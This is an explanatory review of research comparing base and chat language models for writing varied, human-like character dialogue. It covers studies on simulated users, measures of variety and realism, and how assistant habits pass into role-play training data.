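# Generating Character Dialogue with Base or Lightly Tuned Language Models

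## Why character dialogue written by chat models sounds like an assistant

Developers use large language models to write lines for fictional characters and simulated people, such as a shopkeeper in a video game, a companion in a role-play app, or a customer used to test a company's support bot. Some of this text goes straight to an audience, and much of it becomes training data for another, usually smaller, model that will play characters. In most of these projects, developers generate the lines by giving a description of the character to a chat model, like those behind ChatGPT or Claude.

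Characters written by chat models tend to resemble one another. People who ought to be curt, evasive or bored are instead courteous and forthcoming, and they explain what they want in full sentences. The alternative is to draft the dialogue with a base model, which has not been trained as an assistant, and to use a chat model, if at all, to pick or polish the drafts. Research on this is at an early stage, and most of it concerns simulated users of chatbots, so applying it to fiction takes some inference.

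### Three kinds of model

A base model is a language model trained only to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. It isn't trained to treat its input as a request, so if a user gives it the first half of a letter, it continues the letter.

A chat model is a base model that its developers have trained further to follow instructions and answer as a helpful assistant. Papers also call it an instruct, instruction-tuned or aligned model. A lightly tuned model is a base model with limited further training, for example on human dialogue, but without the full training of an assistant. Papers use these terms loosely, and engineers often say "base model" for whatever model they started from. *Operation Veja* (2026), an opinion paper on role-play training, applies the phrase to systems like GPT-4, which is a chat model by the definition above.

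In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) compared base models with their chat versions by cutting off real dialogues just before a human turn and having each model write the missing line. The base model received only the transcript, ending with the speaker's label and a colon. The chat model received the same transcript plus an instruction to continue as the user and write nothing else.

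In one of these dialogues, a visitor to Cambridge has just booked a restaurant table for eight and still needs a college to visit. The real person asked for some colleges, with phone number, postcode and area. The base version of Mistral-Small-24B, an open-weight model, wrote "Awesome! Well done." and asked for a college attraction in Cambridge. The chat version asked whether the restaurant could take large groups, although the table for eight was already confirmed, and explained that it wanted the best experience for its friends before turning to the colleges. Base models also produce bad lines. When another conversation turned to which version of ChatGPT was speaking, the same base model wrote "How can we make you the me?"

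The best example of a lightly tuned model is UserLM-8b, which Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) describe in *Flipping the Dialogue*. They trained the base version of Llama 3 8B on 343,951 real conversations between people and ChatGPT to produce the human's side. In one test, a simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replies that it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. A person who wanted to know the answer wouldn't supply it. UserLM-8b stayed in the user's role about 94% of the time. Chat models instructed to play the user gave an answer in roughly 20 to 60% of conversations, and GPT-4o did worst of the four.

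### Assistant habits

That slip is an extreme case of a more common problem. Chat models carry assistant habits into a character's lines because their training rewarded those habits in an assistant. The habits are ready agreement, offers of help, tidy summaries, uniform politeness, and stating every goal outright. Kang and colleagues counted the last of these, which is the easiest to measure.

They used DialOp, a collection of conversations in which two people plan a day's travel. One of them, the "user", has a private list of preferences, and the other suggests places to go. In one conversation, the list had ten items, including caution about COVID and a preference for outdoor seating. The partner opened by asking how the user was doing. The human user answered, "Great, I'm alright! Thanks." The base model replied, "I am doing great. Thanks." The chat model replied that it was good, was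 in town for the day, and wanted recommendations, preferably for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating.

The chat model's reply accurately repeats facts from the list, but the question was a greeting, and hardly anyone answers a greeting by reciting facts. The fault would be worse in fiction, where a scene often depends on what a character holds back.

To see how general this was, Kang and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, mark every assigned preference that each user turn actively expressed. Averages for the chat models ranged from 2.8 to 6.6 preferences per utterance, compared with 0.9 to 1.2 for the base models and 0.9 for people.

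The paper cautions that chat models tend to copy the wording of the preference list, while base models paraphrase it, and that the annotator catches copied phrases more easily. It attributes the gap more to how the preferences are expressed than to how often, so the multiple of three to seven is probably too high. The agreement between base models and people looks safer, because people presumably paraphrase as well. Not every example follows the same pattern. In another DialOp conversation, about a family outing, the person volunteered that there was time for only two more places and named one of them, while the chat model only asked about vegetarian food.

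Naous and colleagues found that careful prompting did not make chat models write like real users. Their prompts told the models to spread information over several turns, keep it short and make the occasional typo, and they kept whichever prompt best fitted real user text. In GPT-4o's turns, 7.7% of the words overlapped with the statement of the user's goal, against 2.7% for UserLM-8b and 1.7% for real people. The users simulated by chat models were also too agreeable. When the assistant said it didn't know something and proposed a different topic, GPT-4o stuck to its original question in 71% of cases and UserLM-8b in 95%. Naous and colleagues suspect this is because chat models tend to please whoever they are talking to.

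All of this evidence is about simulated users and chat models that are no longer near the frontier (GPT-4o and open-weight models of up to 24 billion parameters). Neither paper can show how far the strongest chat models of 2026 share the habit when given a careful prompt.

### The mixture-of-speakers account

Kang and colleagues have an explanation for the difference. On their account human dialogue is a mixture of many speakers, and a base model learns the whole mixture. They write it as

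p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

The context c is the conversation so far, u is a possible next utterance, and p(u | c) is the probability that u comes next. The speaker's state, z, is who they are and what they feel, believe and want. The term p(z | c) is the probability that the speaker is in state z, given the conversation so far, and p(u | c, z) is the probability that a speaker in that state would say u next. The integral adds up the product of these two probabilities over every possible z. In effect, the model samples a speaker who fits the context and then samples an utterance from that speaker.

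Suppose only two sorts of people could be answering "how are you?" One sort gives a short pleasantry 90% of the time. The other usually gets straight down to business and gives a pleasantry only 10% of the time. If the context makes the two equally likely, the chance of a pleasantry is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 50%. If further training then puts 95% of the weight on the businesslike sort, the chance falls to 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1, or 14%. Each sort still gives pleasantries at the same rate, but the model now draws the first sort only 5% of the time.

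On this account, developers train assistants to give the same sort of answer in one consistent voice, whoever is asking. The part of z that represents personality therefore largely stops depending on the context, and p(z | c) varies only over things like goals. This fits the travel-planning case, where the user written by the chat model had the right goals but wasn't a particular person who could be coy, distracted or tired about them. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (Moon, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the same research group, contrasts a "mixture of voices" with a "single voice". It adds that the missing voices are disproportionately the unattractive ones, and calls this the Lake Wobegon effect, after the fictional town where all the children are above average. As support, it cites an earlier study in which personas written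 by chat models notably lacked life's difficulties and bad experiences.

This account is a proposed model of what happens. The experiments don't measure it directly, because they compare what models write and training text carries no labels for z. Kang and colleagues cite some evidence from inside the models, a 2026 paper by Lu and colleagues called *The Assistant Axis*. They describe it as tracing the loss of variety to an "assistant axis" in a model's internal activations that persists even when the prompt assigns a persona. That fits the account but doesn't measure p(z | c). The argument that a base model matches the human mixture is mathematical. Training minimises the divergence between the model's predictions and the text it learns from, so with enough data and training the two should converge. The model would then match human conversation only if the text is a fair sample of it, and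 Kang and colleagues concede that web text over-represents some people and some ways of talking. Moon and colleagues' statement that base models "exactly model" the voices of billions of users goes well beyond what this argument supports.

Assistant training might instead leave the range of speakers unchanged and shrink p(u | c, z), so that each speaker has only a handful of favourite lines. This would produce much the same output. Kang and colleagues observed the lines but not the speakers, so the loss of variety they measured in chat models fits either explanation. The difference matters to someone building a cast of characters. The characters will sound like one another if the range of z has narrowed, but they may sound distinct and still repeat themselves if each speaker's repertoire has narrowed.

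The breadth of base models also has a drawback. A few traits ("a retired nurse, sixty, impatient") fit many people, so a base model started twice from the same short description may produce two different characters. Kang and colleagues don't regard this as an error, since the description never specified an individual, but it's a nuisance for a writer who needs the same nurse in a later chapter. Base models also sometimes drift out of the conversation, which is partly why Kang and colleagues pair them with a chat model that chooses among their drafts.

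### How the habits get into role-play data

Some role-play datasets come from novels, scripts or crowd workers. In fully synthetic ones, a chat model writes both the characters and their lines. *OpenCharacter* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), from Tencent's AI lab in Seattle, is a well-documented example. The team started with one-sentence descriptions of people from Persona Hub, a public collection, and had GPT-4o expand about 20,000 of them into profiles with a name, age, appearance, history and personality. They then tried two ways of getting dialogue for these characters.

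In the first method, rewriting, a chat model took existing question-and-answer pairs of the kind used to train assistants and reworded each answer as the character would have put it. In the second, generation, the chat model saw only the profile and the question and wrote a new answer in character. The researchers assigned three characters to each of about 102,000 questions, and the published set has 306,000 exchanges.

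A small model trained on generated answers scored 4.64 out of 5 on a role-play benchmark, against 4.21 for one trained on rewritten answers. Llama 3 70B Instruct wrote both sets of answers, using the same questions. Wang and colleagues were surprised, and attribute the result to the mediocre quality of the original answers. They would still use rewriting for novels and games, where a newly generated answer might introduce facts that don't belong in the fictional world. GPT-4o did the scoring, on measures such as consistency with the persona, and none of these measures compared the lines with human writing.

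The recipe builds in much of the assistant's behavior. The writing prompts open with "You are a helpful assistant." In the conversations, a user asks for something and the character provides it. The instructions that accompany each character in training end with "Be helpful and harmless to the user's requests." It is hard to see how this dataset would come to include a sulky teenager who won't answer.

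More recently, developers have noticed part of the problem. For the *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026), Kuaishou GameMind Lab had Claude 3.7 Sonnet play the characters and a smaller chat model, Qwen2.5-14B, play the users talking to them. Ten different user profiles, with slang and missing punctuation, did not make the users realistic enough. The lab therefore added a temporary instruction just before a user's turn, such as to be uncooperative or change the subject, but still had Claude write the characters' lines.

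A model trained on such data picks up its style as well as its content. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) trained two copies of one base model, each on a different chat model's answers to the same prompts. A classifier could then tell the two copies' outputs apart with 98.9% accuracy. Conversely, training two different base models on the same ChatGPT dialogues made their outputs hard to distinguish, lowering accuracy from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing would give 50%.

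Later training doesn't remove the traces either. In *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined twelve public models. All twelve came from models trained on answers by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and other groups had since trained them further, mostly without new R1 answers. Their method identified R1 as the source for all twelve using only patterns of grammar (sequences of three to five parts of speech).

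Having a second model rewrite a chat model's text may obscure which model wrote it without making it less recognizable as machine writing. In *Idiosyncrasies*, paraphrasing by another model barely hid the source, and a classifier trained on the paraphrases still identified the original chat model 91% of the time. *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (2026) reports a much larger drop in identification accuracy, from 98.7% to 53.1% after paraphrasing and to 29.0% after a change of style, but the rewritten text could still be distinguished from the human writing in the comparison.

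These studies show that students inherit a recognisable style in vocabulary, formatting and grammar. They did not look for deference or oversharing in characters, so it is an inference, though a reasonable one, that students inherit those traits in the same way. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), which found that students matched their teachers in the length of their reasoning and answers, offers a suggestive case. One student, trained on answers from Kimi K3, had to reply as Mervin, a grumpy neighbour who had once installed the same doorbell. Its reply dealt with the doorbell but ignored the character. This is a single example, and a different student might have done the same for other reasons.

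Starting from a base model doesn't prevent dialogue from sounding like an assistant if a chat model wrote the training data. Wang and colleagues trained both the base and the chat version of Llama 3 8B on their synthetic answers. The base version scored within 0.16 points of the chat version on every data recipe they tried, and within 0.05 on the best one.

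## How base and chat models compare in variety, realism and quality

Base models write more varied text than the chat models built from them, and in most comparisons their dialogue is also closer to what people write. However, their individual lines are usually worse. Whether a base model is worth using depends on how much variety it adds, how much quality it loses, and whether a better prompt could get the same variety from a chat model. Most of the evidence comes from simulated users, emails and school maths problems, with a little from poems and short stories.

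### Variety

To measure variety, researchers run one prompt many times and compare the outputs, often by embedding similarity. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and close to 0 if the texts have little in common. Researchers average the cosine over every pair of outputs, and a lower average means more variety.

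*BARE* (Zhu, Asawa and colleagues, 2025) used embedding similarity to compare the variety of training data written by the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 70B. Lower similarity means more variety. Each model was given three examples and then wrote 500 or 1,000 new items. The average similarity on school maths problems was 0.313 for the base model and 0.421 for the chat model, and on emails it was 0.350 and 0.450. The chat model produced less variety even though it ran at a temperature of 1.0 and the base model at 0.7. A higher temperature makes a model choose unlikely words more often, which should increase variety.

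In another of their tasks, the models wrote posts for Usenet, an early network of discussion boards, and chose which of 20 boards each post belonged to. Across 500 posts, the base model used every board except one about religion, while the chat model used 14 (a figure caption in the paper gives 60%, which would be 12).

The base model was less varied than the chat model on one of the four tasks, writing coding questions with answers. Its average similarity was 0.468, against 0.389 for the chat model, because it kept repeating phrases from the three examples in its prompt. A base model shown three sample conversations may repeat phrases from them in the same way.

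Zhu and colleagues tested whether a chat model could do as well as a base model when prompted for more variety. They used GPT-4o because the Llama chat models often responded badly to such complicated prompts. For maths problems, GPT-4o scored 0.427 with plain repeated sampling, where lower is better. The score fell to 0.398 when they asked for each problem to differ from the earlier ones, to 0.347 when they asked for several problems in one reply, and to 0.308, matching the base model, when they gave it a different persona each time. Randomly changing the examples in the prompt raised the score to 0.463.

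Asking GPT-4o for several emails in one reply lowered its score from 0.574 to 0.363, close to the base model's 0.350. That drop seems to contradict Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that prompting does not meaningfully improve the variety of emails. Their data support the weaker claim that some prompts close most of the gap on some tasks, but that nobody can be sure in advance which prompt will work.

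They also discount the persona result, because the personas mostly changed the flavour text of the maths problems, not their content. That objection would matter less in fiction, where much of what the writer wants is the way a character says something. But the score of 0.308 is not evidence of distinct voices either, because embedding similarity mainly tracks what a text is about. A problem about a baker and a problem about a pilot would count as different even if both were written in the same cheerful voice.

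Kang and colleagues measured variety in dialogue itself. They had each model write eight continuations of the same conversation and scored them in several ways, two of which are worth knowing. Self-BLEU measures shared wording. It takes each continuation in turn and scores how many short runs of words also appear in the other seven, so a low score means that the wording varies. The Vendi score estimates how many truly different continuations there are. It starts from a table of the embedding similarities between every pair and is defined as

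Vendi = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of that table, scaled to add up to 1. Eight completely unrelated lines would score 8. Lines that all mean the same thing would score about 1, and lines that fall into two equal groups, each with a single meaning, would score about 2.

On Reddit conversations, the base models' Vendi scores ranged from 6.2 to 6.5 and the chat models' from 3.3 to 5.1. Self-BLEU was below 0.02 for every base model and between 0.05 and 0.31 for the chat models. Kang and colleagues removed exact duplicates before calculating these scores, so the scores probably understate the chat models' repetition.

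The two measures can disagree. On WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and ChatGPT, the chat version of Mistral-Small-24B repeated less wording across its continuations than the base version did (Self-BLEU of 0.06 against 0.09), but its continuations varied less in meaning (Vendi score of 5.5 against 6.0).

Chat models also make more predictable choices. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, had versions of Llama 3.1 play hide-and-seek against a program that could see the probability the model gave to each hiding place and always searched the most likely one. A perfectly random player would escape about 85% of the time. The 70B base model escaped in 75.5% of rounds, Meta's own chat version in 31.0%, and the best of the four chat versions in 53.1%. These results suggest that a chat model asked repeatedly what a frightened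 character does next will keep returning to the same answer.

### Closeness to human dialogue

Random words would score well on every measure of variety so far, so a writer also needs to know whether the lines sound like something a person would say.

One way to check is perplexity, which measures how much a text surprises a model. A language model reads text in tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to each possible next token. For a text of T tokens y₁ to y_T that follows a conversation c, the perplexity is

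PPL = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(yₜ | c, y₁ … yₜ₋₁))

A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Kang and colleagues calculated each model's perplexity on the real person's reply and on the model's own reply. A model that writes as people do should have about the same perplexity on both.

Their results for Reddit, with the base model first and its chat version second in each cell, include these four pairs:

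| Model | Perplexity on human replies | Perplexity on its own replies | Vendi score (out of 8) | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.2 / 23.2 | 19.3 / 6.9 | 6.4 / 4.8 | 0.97 / 0.69 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 10.7 / 13.4 | 17.2 / 10.4 | 6.2 / 5.1 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 12.9 / 32.2 | 16.5 / 2.8 | 6.4 / 4.1 | 0.97 / 0.77 |
| Qwen3-14B | 13.3 / 86.0 | 21.2 / 3.3 | 6.3 / 3.3 | 0.96 / 0.78 |

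The chat models have low perplexity on their own replies and high perplexity on people's replies. Qwen3-14B is the most extreme case, but its chat version is trained to reason before it answers, which may inflate its perplexity on replies that don't include reasoning. Moon and colleagues also found that chat models' perplexity on human Reddit text was typically 50 to 100% higher than that of their base versions. The two papers come from overlapping teams, so this is not really independent confirmation.

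Base models err slightly in the other direction, with higher perplexity on their own replies than on people's. Kang and colleagues call this near-parity, which fits the Reddit results but understates the gap on WildChat, where the Mistral base model's perplexity was 3.6 on human messages and 9.0 on its own. Base models seem to choose improbable continuations more often than people do, which would fit with the odd lines they sometimes produce.

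The last column of the table is MAUVE, a score for how closely a whole set of model replies resembles a set of human ones. The method embeds all the replies, sorts them into clusters and counts how many from each set land in each cluster. A model loses points for writing things people rarely write and for never writing things people often write. A score of 1 means the two sets are indistinguishable.

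Base models scored 0.95 to 0.97 on Reddit, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat (another collection of chatbot conversations), except for Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 0.86 and 0.82 on the two chatbot collections. Chat models scored 0.41 to 0.90 across the three.

These scores are impressive, but MAUVE compares only the replies, without the conversations they belong to. Shuffling a model's replies so that each one answered the wrong person would not change its score. A score of 0.97 therefore shows that a base model writes the sorts of things Reddit users write, but not that its replies fit the comments they respond to.

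Scores were also much lower when the speaker had a task to complete. On MultiWOZ, where people book restaurants and trains in Cambridge, base models scored 0.62 to 0.71 and chat models scored 0.35 to 0.75. On the DialOp travel-planning conversations, base models scored 0.46 to 0.64 and chat models scored 0.08 to 0.49. A scene in a story is usually more like these conversations than a Reddit thread, because the writer has already decided what the character wants. Writers who draft such scenes with a base model can therefore expect results closer to these lower scores.

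#### The Qwen2.5 exception

In another test on MultiWOZ, Kang and colleagues labelled every user turn with its dialogue acts, such as informing, requesting or thanking. They then compared how often the models and the people produced each act and each sequence of two or three acts. They measured the difference with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

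For sequences of three, most base models came closer to people than their chat versions did. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.346 as a base model and 0.407 as a chat model, where lower scores are closer. Qwen3-14B scored 0.331 and 0.389, and Mistral scored 0.330 and 0.346. The labelling program matched the human annotation exactly on only 88.6% of real turns, so a gap as small as Mistral's is weak evidence of a difference.

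With Qwen2.5, the chat models did as well as the base models or better. The 14B chat model scored 0.321 on sequences of three, against 0.325 for the base model, and was clearly ahead on single acts (0.119 against 0.175). The 7B pair followed the same pattern. Kang and colleagues mention only Qwen2.5 as an exception, but in their full results the chat version of Qwen3-8B was also ahead on single acts (0.138 against 0.190), though slightly behind on sequences.

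It isn't clear why Qwen2.5 is different. Its 14B chat version also had a higher MAUVE score on MultiWOZ than the base model, 0.75 against 0.71. But by the Vendi score, its eight continuations were equivalent to only 2.6 distinct ones, compared with 4.9 for the base model. So its continuations made the right kind of move at the right moment, but in much the same way each time. That may be all a writer needs for a single line of dialogue, but it would be a serious fault in a dataset of ten thousand lines.

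#### Human behavior outside conversation

The largest comparison of base and post-trained models covers psychology experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, assembled transcripts from 208,021 participants, containing almost 26 million responses. In one experiment, people saw strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and pressed one key for a real word and another for an invented one. The researchers measured the probability each model gave to the key the participant pressed.

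Base models beat their post-trained versions in almost every direct comparison across the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families, but the differences were small. Binz and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models were worse by 0.11 standard deviations on average and reasoning models by 0.14 (Cohen's d, where 0.2 is conventionally a small effect). Chat models' best guesses also became less accurate, which wouldn't have happened if the models had merely become too sure of the most common human answer.

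For someone choosing a model today, the more useful finding is that the gap between base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen grew with each generation, from 0.02 for Qwen2 to 0.04 for Qwen2.5, 0.13 for Qwen3 and 0.16 for Qwen3.5. Base models became more like people, while post-training removed more of that likeness. This is only one family, but it is evidence against the idea that the problem will disappear as chat models improve. The small gap for Qwen2.5 is also consistent with its good results on dialogue acts, though its chat versions still lost a lot of variety on Reddit.

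Moon and colleagues tested whether simulated groups of people behave like real ones. In their main experiment, Americans with known party loyalties split a sum of money with a stranger from their own party or the other one. In a 2019 study, human participants gave an average of 2.40 more to strangers from their own party. Moon and colleagues ran the simulation with the base version of Mistral-Small-24B, gave each simulated participant a long life story, stated the year and filtered out inconsistent answers. The resulting difference was 2.38, compared with 1.14 without the year and the filtering.

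A base model can reproduce a group's bias closely, given enough preparation. The experiment doesn't show that a chat model would have done worse, because it used only base models. The simulation matched the gap between what people gave their own party and the other party better than it matched the amounts themselves. In the rerun of an earlier study, simulated Republicans gave 3.95 to fellow Republicans and 3.38 to Democrats, while real ones gave 3.21 and 2.56.

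### The cost in quality

In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured both variety and quality in a pilot for BACo, a method that switches between a base and a chat model while writing. They took a set of open-ended WildChat prompts, sampled ten responses to each, grouped the responses that meant the same thing and counted the groups. The base version of Llama 3 8B averaged 8.13 groups per prompt and the chat version 2.58. They then scored every response with a reward model, which is trained to predict which of two responses people would prefer. The base model averaged 1.28 and the chat model 7.62.

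The test favored the chat model, which may exaggerate the base model's large loss of quality. The prompts were requests that people had typed to a chatbot, which base models aren't trained to answer. When the base model drifts off topic, the reward model gives the response a lower score. That response probably also inflates the variety score, since it differs in meaning from the other nine and so counts as a new group.

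Reward model scores also may not be a fair measure of character speech. Reward models learn mostly from choices between assistant answers, which favor clear, complete and pleasant ones. If a shopkeeper in a story replies "We're shut" to a polite question, that may be an excellent line, but it would be a bad answer from an assistant. A reward model is likely to give it a low score, and it will also give incoherent lines low scores, so an average of 1.28 doesn't show how many of the responses were rude and how many were incoherent.

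The pilot is still good evidence that base drafts need screening, since some of those responses were surely broken, but it is poor evidence of how much worse a base model's character lines are. A dataset builder could learn more by running the same reward model on dialogue from published fiction. If good human lines also score badly, the reward model is measuring assistant-like style.

Human judges have a similar bias, as West and Potts found with poems. They had three 70B models write four-line poems on everyday topics: the Llama 3.1 base model, Meta's chat version, and a chat version trained with a recipe called Tulu 3. For each of four topics, they took five poems per model and paid annotators to compare random pairs. In separate sets of comparisons, annotators judged which poem was more original, which was more pleasant and which they preferred. Each topic and question formed a contest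 among 15 poems, making 12 contests and 720 comparisons in all.

The base model wrote the most original poem in all four contests for originality. It won none of the four for pleasantness and one of the four for preference. Its winning poem about coffee has the line "Kicked inside my synapses; wake up brain!" The poem by Meta's chat version has "In brewed aroma delight takes flight". Preference correlated weakly with pleasantness (rank correlation 0.34) and hardly at all with originality (−0.08). Developers train chat models on this sort of preference, which could help explain how originality gets lost.

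The base model's poems were generally the least liked in the preference contests, with a median rank of 10.5 out of 15, the worst of the three models. But its best poem sometimes won, which is encouraging for a writer who plans to sample many drafts and keep a few. The contests left out the base model's outright failures, because West and Potts kept sampling until they had 20 poems of the right length from each model.

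Zhu and colleagues also had trouble judging the quality of single items. They mixed one synthetic item with three real ones and asked GPT-4o to pick out the worst. A judge that guessed at random would miss the synthetic item 75% of the time. GPT-4o generally missed the chat model's items more often than the base model's, and in some cases the rate was well above 75%, which means it rated the synthetic item above real data. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to typicality. A chat model writes the most common kind of item, while real data includes unusual ones, which the judge mistakes for fakes. On the coding task, the base model's copying raised its score because the phrases it copied were real.

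Kang and colleagues make the same argument about a 2025 Turing test by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, in which judges took a GPT model for the human about 70% of the time in one condition. Real people vary, so some of what they say will seem less human than average. A model that always gives the most human-sounding reply will beat them because it lacks this variation, which also makes it less like a population of people. Comparing base and chat drafts one line at a time will therefore tend to favour the chat model, even if its finished cast is duller.

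When the text is meant for training another model, variety can make up for weaker examples. Zhu and colleagues trained one copy of a small Llama chat model on maths problems written by the 70B base model and another on problems written by the 70B chat model. The first solved 22.5% of a standard set of school problems and the second 17.8%, even though the base model's problems were often worse and sometimes came with wrong answers. The test used 500 questions, so chance could account for a good part of the gap. The result may also not hold for role-play models trained on incoherent dialogue, because training for arithmetic mostly needs a wide range of problems.

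### From users and emails to fictional characters

The closest thing to a test on fiction comes from Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*. They had matched base and chat models continue the openings of human texts in five genres: creative fiction, news, opinion pieces, college essays and scientific abstracts. The fiction came from a collection of short stories that people wrote in response to prompts. They kept only continuations within 20% of the length of the human original, so that length could not explain the results.

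Their first measure was overlap with a huge collection of text from before 2023, most of which people had written. For each word in a continuation, they found the longest run of words starting there that also appears in the collection, then averaged the lengths of these runs. Human continuations overlapped most in all five genres, including fiction, followed by base models and then chat models. However, a model can raise its score by reproducing passages it has memorised. Base models do copy, as the coding task showed, so some of their lead over chat models may come from copying.

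The second measure was how often AI-text detectors flagged each continuation. Pangram, one of the most accurate detectors in the study's own checks, flagged 98.5% of the chat models' continuations and 9.2% of the base models'. GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%. These figures pool all five genres. Anand and colleagues had already thrown out degenerate base-model continuations and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 help choose among the rest. A dataset builder would do something similar, so the comparison is a reasonable guide to the text they would keep. It doesn't show that the base models' stories were good, because detectors are trained to spot AI writing, most of which presumably comes from chat models, and a dull or confused story can go unflagged if it lacks that style.

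Together with the other studies, this suggests that chat models will probably repeat themselves in character dialogue, and in a recognisable style. Researchers have seen this in maths problems, emails, Reddit replies, chatbot requests, poems and stories, using different models and measures. The size of the effect varied so much between tasks that it can't be predicted for character dialogue.

The realism results are harder to apply to fictional dialogue. Kang and colleagues could compare each line with what a real person said at that point, but no such person exists for a ship's captain in a fantasy novel. Good fictional dialogue also differs from ordinary talk in that it usually conveys more in fewer words. A base model has been trained on many novels as well as forums, so it may well be able to write that way, but a high MAUVE score on Reddit doesn't prove that it can.

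A bigger gap in the evidence is that all these variety scores come from repeated attempts at the same prompt. Someone writing a cast of characters needs voice diversity, meaning that a nurse sounds different from a captain. They also need each character to stay consistent, which a base model's breadth makes harder. None of these comparisons measured either, so a high Vendi score suggests only that a model can produce varied text.

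A further result suggests a limit that base and chat models share. Binz and colleagues added facts about each participant to the prompt, such as age, gender, nationality, education and any clinical diagnosis. This made almost no difference to how well either kind of model predicted that person's responses, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02. Pressing a key in an experiment is very different from speaking in character, but the result fits the point that a few traits don't identify one person.

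Kang and colleagues add that base and chat models both simulate ignorance poorly. A simulated ten-year-old or poorly educated farmhand will know too much. Base models do reproduce many of the mistakes and half-truths typical of people, though usually less often than people make them. Kang and colleagues give no figures for this.

Finally, nearly all of these studies compare a base model with its own chat version. That is the right way to isolate the effect of chat training, but developers face a different choice, because the strongest chat models have no public base version and base versions of open models are becoming scarcer. The model that best predicted people in Binz and colleagues' tests was the 72B version of Qwen2.5, from 2024, and they note that the latest Qwen generations have no base models in the larger sizes. A developer who wants a base model may have to use one that is older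 or smaller than the chat model it would replace, and comparisons of matched versions don't measure how much of the base model's advantage would remain in that case.

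## Prompting a base model to write character dialogue

A base model doesn't follow instructions, so a writer controls it by choosing the model and the text for it to continue. Researchers developed most of the technique using simulated survey respondents and small talk, so fiction writers have to adapt it.

### Choosing a checkpoint

Developers usually use the name "base" for the last checkpoint (saved copy of a model) before instruction tuning, but that model may already have picked up assistant habits from its training text. Web pages collected since ChatGPT came out in late 2022 include a good deal of its output, and developers can also mix instruction data (requests paired with assistant-style answers) into the later part of pretraining.

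The researchers behind *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) took this possibility seriously. They could not exclude that recent base models such as Llama and Mistral had trained on other models' outputs. Their most important base model was davinci-002, an older OpenAI model that they considered relatively clean. (They also tried the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which wrote usable English but not usable Czech, so writers working in smaller languages should check that first.)

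This is only a suspicion about the training data. The steady improvement of Qwen's base models in the psychology experiments is evidence against it, since that improvement would be odd if each generation had also been trained on much more assistant text. But it doesn't settle the question for dialogue.

One developer does explain how its checkpoints differ. Arcee AI's *Trinity Large*, the announcement of a model with about 400 billion parameters, lists two checkpoints that could both pass for base models. Arcee saved the first, TrueBase, after 10 trillion tokens, with no instruction data and before the anneal, a late stage in which developers shrink the size of each training update. It saved the other after the full 17 trillion. According to its model card, Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Base*, this second checkpoint comes after the anneals but before any instruction tuning. The contrast with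 TrueBase implies that the last 7 trillion tokens included some instruction data.

VentureBeat's description of TrueBase as a way to study what a model learns "from raw data alone" goes further than Arcee's own claim. Leaving out instruction data doesn't remove every web page that contains a pasted ChatGPT answer.

TrueBase also takes a lot of memory to run. It uses only about 13 billion parameters for each token, but a server has to hold all 398 billion, which take up roughly 800 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Arcee AI offers it mainly for research and further training, under a licence that permits commercial use.

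Smaller base models are easier to work with. Kang and colleagues tested seven of them in their 2026 paper on tandem models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Mistral-Small-24B, Qwen2.5 at 7B and 14B, and Qwen3 at 8B and 14B. Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and Gemma 2 27B have open base versions too. Models that came out before ChatGPT, such as GPT-J (2021) and OPT (2022), can't have been trained on its transcripts, but their writing is weaker.

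### Helpful characters inside a base model

Even a clean base model can write helpful characters, because the web has many examples of them. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) found that such characters are a large part of what assistant training builds on.

As a model writes, each of its layers represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called activations. Lu and colleagues had chat models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from editor to jester, and averaged the activations for each role. They also averaged the activations for answers the models gave as their default assistant persona. The Assistant Axis is this average minus the mean of the role averages. Researchers can push a model towards the assistant persona by adding some of this difference to its activations as it writes, which is called steering.

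The researchers calculated the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the base versions. Since base models don't answer questions reliably, they gave them openings to complete, such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". They generated 400 completions at each steering strength and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 sort them into types.

When steered towards the assistant, both base models wrote more often as therapists, consultants and other supportive professionals, and much less often as people with a religious or spiritual purpose. Their speakers more often described themselves as friendly, kind or helpful. Gemma's speakers also became less outgoing, anxious and stubborn, while Llama's became less creative and curious.

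Lu and colleagues conclude that the assistant is mostly inherited from helpful human types that the base model already knew, and that ideas such as being an AI come later. Both base models date from 2024, so some of the helpfulness might come from chatbot text in their training data. But the completions mostly described human jobs, which favors Lu and colleagues' explanation.

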